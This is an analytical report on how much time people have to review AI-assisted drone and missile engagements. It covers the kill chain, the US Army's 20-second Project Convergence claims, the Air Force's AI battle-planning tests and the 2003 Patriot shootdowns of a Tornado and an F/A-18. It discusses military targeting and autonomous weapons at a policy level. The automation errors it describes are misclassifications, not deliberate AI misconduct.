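# Human review in drone engagements that last seconds

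## The steps from detecting a target to attacking it, and where a person can intervene

A military attack usually involves several people. A sensor, such as a drone's camera, detects something. Someone identifies and locates it, a commander decides whether to attack it, and a crew fires a weapon. Until recently, much of the delay came from people reading images and passing messages to each other. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does a good part of that work. After a 2020 trial in the Arizona desert, US Army officials said they had cut the time from collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to fire from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020). Defenders also tend to detect small drones late, which leaves less time for these steps.

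The US Army and the Ukrainian defence ministry both promise that a person still decides whether to attack. That promise means little if the person has no time to look at the evidence or no way to stop the weapon. In this report, human review means that a person examines the grounds for an attack with enough time and information to reject it, so pressing an approval button is not enough on its own.

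### The kill chain in one drone attack

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from first detecting a target to checking the result of the attack. The usual version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The wording goes back to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that his service would soon be able to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

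An invented but ordinary attack in Ukraine shows what happens at each step. It uses real equipment, which the think tank CSIS describes in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The procedure follows the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, which describes the six steps in more detail than any public Ukrainian document.

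The find step produces only a candidate target. For example, a reconnaissance drone films a tree line, and software marks one shape in the video as a possible vehicle. In the fix step, the crew, with or without software, must establish exactly where and what the object is. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, so an object that closely matches a tank may still be a decoy. US doctrine calls for identifying whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then, where possible, what its operators intend to do. Staff also estimate the target's "window of vulnerability", or how long it will remain possible to attack.

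During the track step, the drone keeps its camera on the vehicle until a weapon arrives. If the vehicle drives under trees and a vehicle comes out at the other end, the crew cannot assume that it is the same one. Under the doctrine, they go back to the fix step, or even to the beginning.

At the target step, staff choose a weapon, here a second drone carrying explosives. They check the rules of engagement, the list of places they may not strike, and the likely harm to civilians, and they obtain approval. According to the doctrine, this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements. Most of the human review also happens here, so shortening this step to speed up the kill chain leaves less time for review.

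In the next step, engage, someone confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack. A pilot then flies the strike drone toward the target, seeing through its camera over a radio link. About a kilometre from the vehicle, onboard software locks on to it and steers the drone the rest of the way, which is known as terminal guidance. CSIS describes a Ukrainian module, ZIR, that locks on from 1 km and can operate autonomously up to 3 km away under heavy jamming. If the radio link drops after the lock, the drone can still complete the attack. In the final step, assess, the reconnaissance drone observes the result and the crew decides whether to attack again.

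Real engagements rarely follow this order. An armed drone that detects its own target can complete the find and fix steps almost at once, and the U.S. Air Force advises staff to run steps in parallel when time is short. As a result, a commander may approve an attack while others are still determining what the target is.

### Which steps AI shortens

Coordinating fire by hand used to take 15 to 20 minutes or longer between an observer detecting a target and the guns opening fire, according to *What is the kill chain* by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The ministry describes AI as a way to shorten every step without replacing any. Recognition software speeds up the find and fix steps, continuous video analysis helps with tracking, and ranking algorithms help staff select a means of attack at the target step.

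The ministry reports the largest time savings in detection, where AI can cut the time analysts spend searching images and video for signs of the enemy by up to 90%. The ministry's Avengers software, which runs inside Ukraine's shared battlefield system Delta, identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. These are the ministry's figures for its own systems, and it gives no figure for false detections, which a person reviewing the output would want to know first.

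The ministry says that the final decision to engage stays with a human. As the other steps get shorter, that decision takes up a growing share of the total time, so anyone trying to save more time will look there next.

Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) reports that Alex Miller, a science adviser to the Army's chief of staff, attributed the faster times at the US Army's 2024 trials partly to simpler procedures, not just to AI. Soldiers had stopped over-classifying information, so they could send it to allies and other services without a person in the middle forwarding it. Someone who only forwards data reviews nothing, so an army can remove that delay without losing any human review. Whether a faster kill chain means a weaker check therefore depends on which steps were shortened.

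### Why militaries want the speed

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine argues that a shorter time between detection and strike gives the enemy less chance to change position or hide, and it treats the time from detection to engagement as the main measure of effectiveness on the battlefield. Speed also matters because the enemy is looking for targets too. Defense One reports that some Russian artillery crews can target a Ukrainian position within three minutes of spotting it, even without an advanced targeting network.

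American generals have also argued that future wars will require faster strikes. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that taking tens of minutes to hit a target after identifying it was probably acceptable against an enemy like Iraq, but would not be against Russia or China (Breaking Defense, *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*). Lieutenant General Ross Coffman said in 2024 that potential enemies have so many missiles that US forces would need to destroy the launchers before they fire, because shooting down the missiles one at a time would not be enough.

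These are all good reasons to find and reach targets sooner, but they have much less bearing on how long the person deciding should take. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives the goal of the Army's leaders as "human decisions at machine speed", a phrase that leaves out the difficulty. A computer can deliver a recommendation in a second, but the person receiving it still has to build up situation awareness, which psychologists define as perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

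### Three different clocks

Press reports on faster targeting often confuse three lengths of time. *Sensor-to-shooter time* runs from collecting the sensor data to ordering a weapon to fire, and excludes the weapon's flight time. The *engagement window* runs from detecting a target to the last moment at which an attack on it can still succeed. The third is the time a person spends deciding, which reports seldom give.

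News reports have described the Army's 20 seconds in different ways. C4ISRNET called it a sensor-to-shooter time. Breaking Defense used the headline "Target Gone In 20 Seconds", although its article counts only the time until the artillery opens fire, before the target is hit. In one of the test engagements, the shell's flight took longer than identifying the target and sending the order. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* referred to a shorter "decision cycle time", which a reader could easily mistake for the time somebody spent thinking. None of these labels shows how many of the 20 seconds an operator spent looking at the target.

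An older strike shows the same gap at a slower pace. On 7 April 2003, at about 2 p.m., someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber towards it at 2:48 p.m., and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a crater. Hussein survived, and US forces captured him eight months later. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts the strike as part of an argument for a faster kill chain, but the timeline doesn't show how much of the roughly 48 minutes before the re-routing went to checking the report.

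The British Army's description of a 2022 exercise, *Project Convergence 22*, divides an attack among a sensor (soldiers who spot the enemy), a decider (the headquarters) and an effector (a rocket launcher). Sending messages among the three faster does not shorten the time the decider takes, unless someone chooses to cut that too.

### How much time is left for review

When the target is coming towards the defender, simple arithmetic gives the most time that a person can have:

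> time left for review = (detection distance − distance by which the target must be hit) ÷ closing speed − machine processing time − weapon's flight time

*Detection distance* is how far away a target is when a sensor first picks it up. It is usually short for small drones that fly low and slow. In *A Methodology for Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre expects defenders to detect these drones later than larger drones or fighter aircraft and to have significantly less time to react. It suggests that commanders will probably have to delegate the decision to lower ranks.

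The *distance by which the target must be hit* is the closest the defender can let the target come. It is more than zero because a drone that explodes just above a barracks still does damage, and because the defender may want room for a second shot. *Closing speed* is the rate at which the gap shrinks, which is the drone's own speed if it flies straight at the place it is attacking. The engagement window is the usable distance divided by the closing speed.

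*Machine processing time* is the time the equipment takes to filter the signal, classify it and display it to a person. This can be a noticeable part of the total time. Ukraine's Zvook network, which uses microphones to listen for drones and cruise missiles, typically gets a detection onto the Delta map within 12 seconds, according to CSIS. The *weapon's flight time* must also be subtracted from the window, because an interceptor launched in the last second arrives too late.

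If the closing speed doubles, the time left for review falls by more than half, because the window halves while processing and flight times stay the same. Requiring a hit farther out reduces review time in two ways when the interceptor starts from the place it is defending, because the window gets shorter and the flight gets longer. Detecting the target farther away gives all of the extra time to the person reviewing, as long as processing takes no longer. With a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, defenders have the most control over detection distance.

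The result is the maximum time for human review, which has to include radio calls, a second opinion, and the time a tired operator takes to turn to the right screen. If the result is zero or negative, nobody can review that attack after detection, whatever the rules of engagement require.

For an attack on a vehicle that may drive off, the window is the staff's estimate of how long the vehicle will stay exposed, not a figure calculated from distance and closing speed. The same two subtractions apply.

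### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in a weapon system's decision to attack. With a human *in the loop*, the system attacks only after a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines *out of the loop* as the system selecting a target and applying force without human authorisation, supervision or intervention.

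If a person in the loop runs out of time to finish checking, the attack does not happen, and the target escapes or gets past the defenses. With a person on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless that person stops it in time. A ten-second limit can therefore be tolerable in one arrangement and dangerous in the other, depending on whether a mistaken attack or a missed one would be worse.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses different categories. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a supervisor can override it.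 Under these definitions, the strike drone in the example above, which flies its last kilometre alone towards a vehicle the pilot picked, would be semi-autonomous even though nobody could stop it once the link had gone.

Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" still has no agreed meaning. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has also lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 a Senate committee approved draft text that would define it to include human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and adequate monitoring data for the people in control. The Association's account of the draft mentions no minimum amount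 of time for review.

### Four points at which a person can act

People can first intervene before launch, by limiting where a weapon may operate, for how long, and what types of target it may attack. To set these limits, they need to know who else is likely to be in the area and have some confidence that this will not change before the limits expire. They do not need a radio link to the weapon, and they can have hours or days to decide. The 2023 directive relies on such limits. It requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to break it off or refer it back to an operator. The U.S. Air Force also says that reaction is much faster when commanders have set out objectives, priorities and guidance before anyone identifies a target. The weakness of deciding this early is that people are approving a type of target in a place they expect to look a certain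 way, before anyone has seen the particular target.

At target selection, a person sees the truck or an image of it. To choose the truck or reject the software's suggestion, the person needs a picture clear enough to tell a vehicle from a decoy and wide enough to show what is next to it. The person also needs a working link to the sensor and enough time to look at each suggestion in the queue.

Approving an attack requires more information than selecting a target, including which weapon will be used, what else it might hit and where friendly troops are. It also requires a link to whoever or whatever fires, and it has to come early enough for a refusal to stop the attack. In some systems different people select the target and approve the attack, as in the British arrangement of sensor and decider. In others one person does both with a single click, so no second person checks the decision.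 The Army's operators in Arizona could accept the software's recommendation with a few clicks of the mouse, and how much review that involved depends on what they had looked at before clicking.

The last chance to intervene is to abort the attack in flight, which places the greatest demands on the equipment. The person needs fresh information after launch, a working link, a weapon built to accept an abort command, and enough flight time left for the command to take effect. An ordinary artillery shell can't accept such a command. A drone may meet all four requirements until it flies into jamming, which is often heaviest near the target. According to CSIS, current Ukrainian practice lets operators override a drone's autonomous functions, and target-lock software lets a drone stay on its target when communication with the operator breaks off. An operator can therefore be able to override a drone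 at one moment and, seconds later in the same flight, lose contact while it continues toward the target.

The order of these points varies with the weapon. For a shell, approval to fire coincides with launch. A drone sent to search an area is already in the air when a person or machine selects a target. So "a human approved the launch" can mean that someone looked carefully at one vehicle, or that someone gave general permission to attack anything of a certain type that turned up.

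### Who sets the deadline

Some deadlines are imposed by physics or by the enemy. If an operator takes another minute to decide about an incoming drone, people may die. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief defends this on the ground that, in a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than letting the machine fire under rules that people set beforehand. US policy makes a similar allowance for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against time-critical or saturation attacks. These weapons can skip the extra senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided that they target only objects such as drones and missiles, not people.

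Other deadlines come from the attacker's wish for speed or volume, and the attacker could relax them. The Cipher Brief reports that the Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week and that people still validate the targets. If they cannot keep up, the commander can add reviewers, shorten the list or accept fewer strikes. The article raises the concern that exhausted staff will approve targets they can no longer evaluate, and it recommends treating an approval rate near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign.

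In many attacks, the deadline is real but the attacker can choose to let it pass. For example, the enemy may be about to move a rocket launcher in four minutes. If the attacker lets it go, the consequences may be minor, or the launcher may fire a salvo at the attacker's troops an hour later. In its doctrine, the Air Force weighs the risks of friendly fire (an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake) and harm to civilians against the lost opportunity. It also acknowledges that a compressed decision is riskier because there is less time to coordinate. For any short deadline, it is useful to ask what would have happened if the person had taken twice as long, and who would have suffered the consequences.

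Defenders can't slow an incoming drone to gain time for review, but somebody decided years earlier how many sensors to buy, how many alerts to send to one screen and whether the interceptor could take a recall order. Those decisions fix most of the terms in the formula before the drone takes off. For each engagement, the question is whether the person had enough time and information to refuse the attack while a refusal could still stop it. If not, the remaining question is whether anyone did the checking earlier, when there was time.

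## Project Convergence 2020: the US Army's cut from twenty minutes to twenty seconds

The best-known claim of an attack cycle lasting tens of seconds comes from Project Convergence, an exercise that the US Army held at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in August and September 2020. According to Roque's *Lessons learned*, an eyewitness report for the defence publisher Janes, the targets were mock-ups in the desert, and cutting the cycle from 20 minutes to 20 seconds was one of the Army's own goals. The Army faced no incoming weapons, so it could have given the approving operator another minute without anyone coming to harm.

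### The demonstrations

On 21 and 23 September, after about six weeks of trials, the Army showed its work to senior officers and reporters. The scenario, a land invasion in 2035, opened with satellites taking images of the battlefield. A ground station in Washington State, 1,300 miles from Yuma, received the images. AI software called Prometheus combined the sensor data and picked out targets, which then appeared on a digital map at Yuma.

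The next program in the chain, FIRESTORM, compares the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and other nearby threats, then recommends which weapon should fire. In this case it recommended a long-range howitzer. Operators approved, and the crew fired at a target 40 km away, as C4ISRNET reported.

Drones had a larger role in the engagements that followed. A scout helicopter used recognition software called Dead Center to find an armoured command vehicle, and a Gray Eagle, a large armed drone, flew in at 300 feet and hit it with a Hellfire missile, according to Aviation Week. In other runs the Gray Eagle carried Dead Center and could identify a threat without sending raw sensor data to a command post. The howitzer later hit a rocket launcher about 56 km away. In the last phase, ground vehicles and a small drone used similar software to search for armoured vehicles,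 and FIRESTORM assigned the targets to mortars and other vehicles.

### What the clock measured

The 20 seconds is a sensor-to-shooter time, so it excludes the shell's flight. Officials said it depended on network quality and the number of relays. Developers told Fox News that the process had gone from as much as 20 minutes to as little as 20 seconds in some cases, which compares the slow end of the old range with the fast end of the new one. Stars and Stripes reported that one whole satellite-to-howitzer engagement, up to the crew firing, took less than a minute.

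According to a U.S. Army article on the exercise, earlier technology took almost 20 minutes to relay information to soldiers, and FIRESTORM could cut this to 32 seconds, rather than 20. Neither the 20-second nor the 32-second figure comes with an average or a number of runs. In Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* (2020), Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the exercise, said during the trials that his team was still collecting data to get an exact figure.

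Army officials gave a better baseline after the 2021 exercise, when they presented their findings at a public CSIS event, *Project Convergence*. Lieutenant General James Richardson said that at the Army's National Training Center, it takes an average of 14 minutes after a soldier sees the opposing force for rounds to land on it. He said the 2021 exercise had cut this to "seconds", but didn't say how many. Gary Lambert, who led the data analysis, said the teams had concentrated on the path from satellite to weapon and had rather forgotten how hard it is to get a satellite into the right place and keep it there. Timing that starts when the satellite collects its data excludes any wait for the satellite to arrive.

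### Misfires and an improvised network

Roque wrote that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its 20-second goal, but reported multiple misfires, after which people at the base began asking whether the network was a single point of failure. *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020), published by the Army's news service, acknowledged that the demonstrations had not hit every target. In one case, a Gray Eagle tried to drop a glide bomb using target data from a second Gray Eagle, but the link between them failed and the target survived. Coffman told reporters that the target recognition software was "brittle" and needed more training, especially for use on the move over rough ground.

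The network was a one-off, and Coffman admitted that it would not scale. Major General Peter Gallagher said in Breaking Defense's *‘Improvised Mode’* (2020) that much of the equipment had probably never connected to anything outside a laboratory until that June, and the main satellite link needed a specialised signals unit whose equipment most of the Army doesn't have. Software engineers rewrote code on site. The 20-second figure therefore comes from good runs on a purpose-built network, and a unit under enemy jamming should expect slower times. In 2021 the Army deliberately degraded satellite navigation and communications in its weekly tests. Richardson said this had an effect but gave no times.

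### Where the saved time came from

The Army gave no step-by-step breakdown, so any division of the 20 minutes is an inference. Most of the evidence suggests that the time went to moving data. Coffman told Fox News that the purpose of the exercise was to get information from the sensor to the weapon faster, and the article with the 32-second figure describes the old 20 minutes as relay time. Translating between message formats also adds delay, and Colonel Toby Magsig, who planned and ran the 2021 exercise, said at the CSIS event that the services' systems used more than 20 formats.

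Matching weapons to targets also took time. Before FIRESTORM, operators had to phone each other to make sure two units were not firing at the same target. In a later Air Force test of a similar task, one participant said it took about 10 minutes without software, although those plans could involve several aircraft and were more complicated than a single artillery shot.

There is no figure for how long the human decision took, either before or after the cut to twenty seconds. Marc Sanzari, a computer scientist on the project, said that FIRESTORM cuts decision-making time, but he was describing software that works out a course of action for the commander, not a reduction in the time a commander needs to judge whether the target is hostile.

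One of the steps the Army cut to save time may have included some human review. According to Fox News, target coordinates no longer had to go up to a higher headquarters before reaching the weapon. Staff there may have checked for friendly troops or asked for a second image, or they may have only forwarded the coordinates. FIRESTORM's shared map would replace part of any such review, because it shows where friendly forces are, but it does not check whether the software has labelled a target correctly.

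### Who approved, and what they could see

A person still had to approve every attack, but the information available depended on the weapon. FIRESTORM could swing a vehicle's roof-mounted gun towards a target, and the gunner then looked through the sights and decided whether to fire. Artillery crews never see their targets. Coffman told Breaking Defense that, for artillery, a person had to confirm that the target was an enemy or a threat before the fire mission went ahead.

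That person could open images and live video from the digital map, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what Prometheus had found. This was a sensible precaution, since an Army official said Prometheus's accuracy was still improving. In the satellite-to-howitzer run, according to Stars and Stripes, a human became involved only after the software had classified and prioritized the target and chosen the weapon. Aviation Week mentions an operator in Washington State who forwarded the target message to Yuma, but not whether the operator examined the target first.

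The person approving a 20-second engagement had less than 20 seconds to decide. That may have been enough at Yuma, where the range was closed and the Army had placed the targets itself. The reporters who attended mention no decoys or civilian vehicles. Quick approval under those conditions does not show that an operator could judge targets well at the same speed on a road with refugees on it.

The network also limits what the reviewer sees. Magsig said that on some days in 2021, units' constant position reports took up 96% of the bandwidth. He wanted to free capacity for the pictures that commanders need before they use lethal weapons, but he expected those pictures to be small packets of data in a future war, not the continuous video of recent wars. A single image may be enough to recognise a rocket launcher, but it is much less useful for judging whether someone is about to walk past it.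 Magsig called the person in this role a human "on the loop", although he described a human in the loop.

### The Air Force's tests of machine-made plans

The US Air Force has since tested similar software and published better figures. Its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) bring company programmers to Las Vegas, where officers try the programmers' tools in simulated battles. DASH 2, in July 2025, covered the same job as FIRESTORM, choosing a weapon for a target someone has already identified.

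Major General Robert Claude said that the software produced 10 plans in roughly eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By the article's calculation, the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave a speed-up of only 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, presumably because the two officers were counting different things.

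Some of the plans would not have worked. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. For one tool, about 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. To catch that error, a reviewer has to know the weather and how the weapon finds its target, and has to think to connect the two.

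DASH 3, in September 2025, moved on to complete battle plans. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool produced them in under a minute, and 97% were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The paper gives no comparable figure for the other tools.

The comparison also put the human planners at a disadvantage. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems under stress, while the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the briefing data for its software beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use. The simulation also did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example. Staff entered effects such as airfield closures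 by hand, so the 97% is weak evidence that the infrared mistake no longer occurs.

A tool that is right 97% of the time would help a tired planner, but a reviewer who finds only one bad plan in 33 may soon stop looking closely. A plan can also be "viable", with the right aircraft, enough fuel and a suitable weapon, and still send the aircraft to bomb the wrong building.

### Whether the saved time could go to review

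If most of the Army's time saving came from data handling, it could have used some of that time for human review. Adding two minutes of review to a 20-second cycle gives 2 minutes 20 seconds, one-sixth of Richardson's 14-minute average. The crew could aim the weapon during the review and be ready to fire as soon as the strike was approved. Meanwhile, the reviewer could get a second image from a different sensor or ask the nearest unit what it can see. The delay would usually do little harm if the target were a parked air-defence vehicle, but a launcher about to fire would justify a shorter review.

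Several people involved in the Air Force tests make a version of this argument. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, said that using AI in decisions frees up time for "the human aspects of warfare". In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, research lead Elizabeth Frost said after a further experiment in 2026 that a well-designed team of people and software can free up an operator's mental resources. Neither said how much longer anyone had spent examining a target.

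The figures the Air Force gives are mostly about volume. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A person reading all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each. The software ranked its suggestions and often gave reasons, so an operator could look at the top few and trust the ranking for the rest. Ohlund welcomed the output because it would let commanders run several kill chains at once.

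In May 2026 the Air Force linked three such tools, one to assess targets, one to match weapons and one to build the full plan. Captain Adam Sochia, who took part, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time, according to Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. That is about ten minutes each, and Sochia did not say how much of it his team spent checking. If a commander asked for three taskings an hour instead of six, the team would still complete three times as many as before and would have twice as long for each.

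## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: a human step added after a fatal error

In Iraq in 2003, unlike in the Arizona trials, the Army faced enemy fire. Its Patriot air-defence batteries were protecting troops from ballistic missiles, and a slow decision could get people killed. Early in the invasion, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado bomber and killed both men on board. Commanders then added a human step before launch. Within two weeks, with that step in place, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 fighter.

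### How a Patriot battery engaged a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where soldiers watch a screen. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track", and software classifies the track as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile based on the object's flight profile, where it came from and whether it is following the rules for friendly air traffic. The result appears on the screen as an icon, as MIT Technology Review describes. The battery also sends a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically.

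The next step depends on the operating mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two modes. Semi-automatic mode, which some writers call manual, keeps a human in the loop, while automatic mode puts the human on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

The engagement software for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much more likely. The Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complicated for a person to direct. The Army was impressed, and over the following years it gave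 its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

In 2003 Patriot batteries were again assigned to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one in 4,500 of these friendly flights for a missile, about half of its missile warnings would have been false.

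### The loss of the Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. The descent matched the Patriot software's profile for an anti-radiation missile. That profile was very broad because it covered missiles from around the world, and the inquiry board thought it should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

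The Patriot crew saw the icon for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track's IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. Ground crew had checked its encrypted signal, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The two men had no reason to use the procedures for flying home without IFF.

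The battery could also have queried Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, but it didn't have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired automatically. The summary doesn't include the firing mode, but its statement that the crew launched the missile suggests that someone approved the shot.

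The crew's IFF check was also weaker than it sounds, because the software had already counted the missing reply as evidence of a missile. The crew were therefore checking the software's conclusion against one of its own inputs. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had access to battalion headquarters' wider picture of the airspace.

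### How long the crew had

A recent paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, puts the time in the Tornado case at "less than ten seconds from detection to kinetic contact" and uses this figure to support a legal minimum for human decisions. The paper cites *Patriot Wars*, but that report doesn't contain the figure. Its closest statement is a remark by Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's air-defence commander at Fort Bliss, about long hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

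The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The time from detection to impact includes both the decision and the missile's flight, so it cannot be shorter than the decision time. The inquiry had British and American witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is the one to use. The ten-second figure may have come from another accident. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which the policy group also cites, gives a reaction time of about ten seconds for the Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

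A minute is still short, and the summary doesn't record how much of it the crew used. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft without the crew having to work anything out. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting would have left them less time to stop it before it reached their radar. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and the board listed that training among the causes.

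### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement. Pilots were nervous too, and a day or two after the loss, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft, and destroyed the radar.

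On 2 April the new arrangement failed in the following sequence:

1. Patriot equipment reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile trajectory, or "ghost track".
2. Two batteries told a command centre that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.
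3. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that they should prepare.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired.
5. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile. There was none, and the seeker locked on to Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18, which was on its way back to its aircraft carrier.

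This is Hawley's 2017 account of the shootdown. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The difference affects which remedy might have worked, but in both accounts people believed a missile was coming.

### Why the added step was not a review

Under the standby rule, a launcher could not fire until a person made it ready. Once ready, a launcher in automatic mode can fire at any track the software has classified as a ballistic missile. The director meant his order as preparation, but in practice it permitted the launcher to fire. As Hawley describes the procedure, no one had to say whether this particular track was real.

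The rule kept a human in the loop only while the launchers were on standby. Once the launchers were ready, the soldiers were again supervising a weapon that would fire unless they stopped it. The director thought he still had to decide whether to fire. Hawley attributes this to him either not knowing which mode the batteries were in or forgetting it under pressure.

A second look also needs new information, and Hawley doesn't mention any that came with the pause. If the two batteries' radars were interfering with each other, as Ding's explanation suggests, both reports had the same cause, and the second added very little evidence, though the reports may have seemed to confirm each other.

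Patriot already had a semi-automatic mode, which waits for a person to authorise each engagement. Hawley regards that mode as too slow for ballistic missiles, which is presumably why commanders kept automatic mode and tried to restrain it.

The tactical director could still have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board later judged that he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias. He thinks the soldiers did what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that they knew they had engaged an F/A-18. US Central Command's investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary gave no details, according to NBC News.

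After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews now needed specific permission from an Air Force controller outside the battery for each engagement. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders also barred crews from setting launchers to fully automatic. Permission might not arrive before a ballistic missile did, and Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so the new rule was never tested against one. It was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

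### Hawley's diagnosis

Neither shootdown surprised Hawley. In 1992 he had written a paper warning the Army about its plans for automatic mode, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. In 2004 General Vane asked Hawley's laboratory to explain why crews had shown what Vane called an "absolute trust in automation".

Much of the problem was training. Crews practised fixed routines, and Hawley reports that the Army's own board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but that information didn't reach the training courses or the crews' operating procedures. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Bode and Watts, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, report that a 22-year-old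 second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado.

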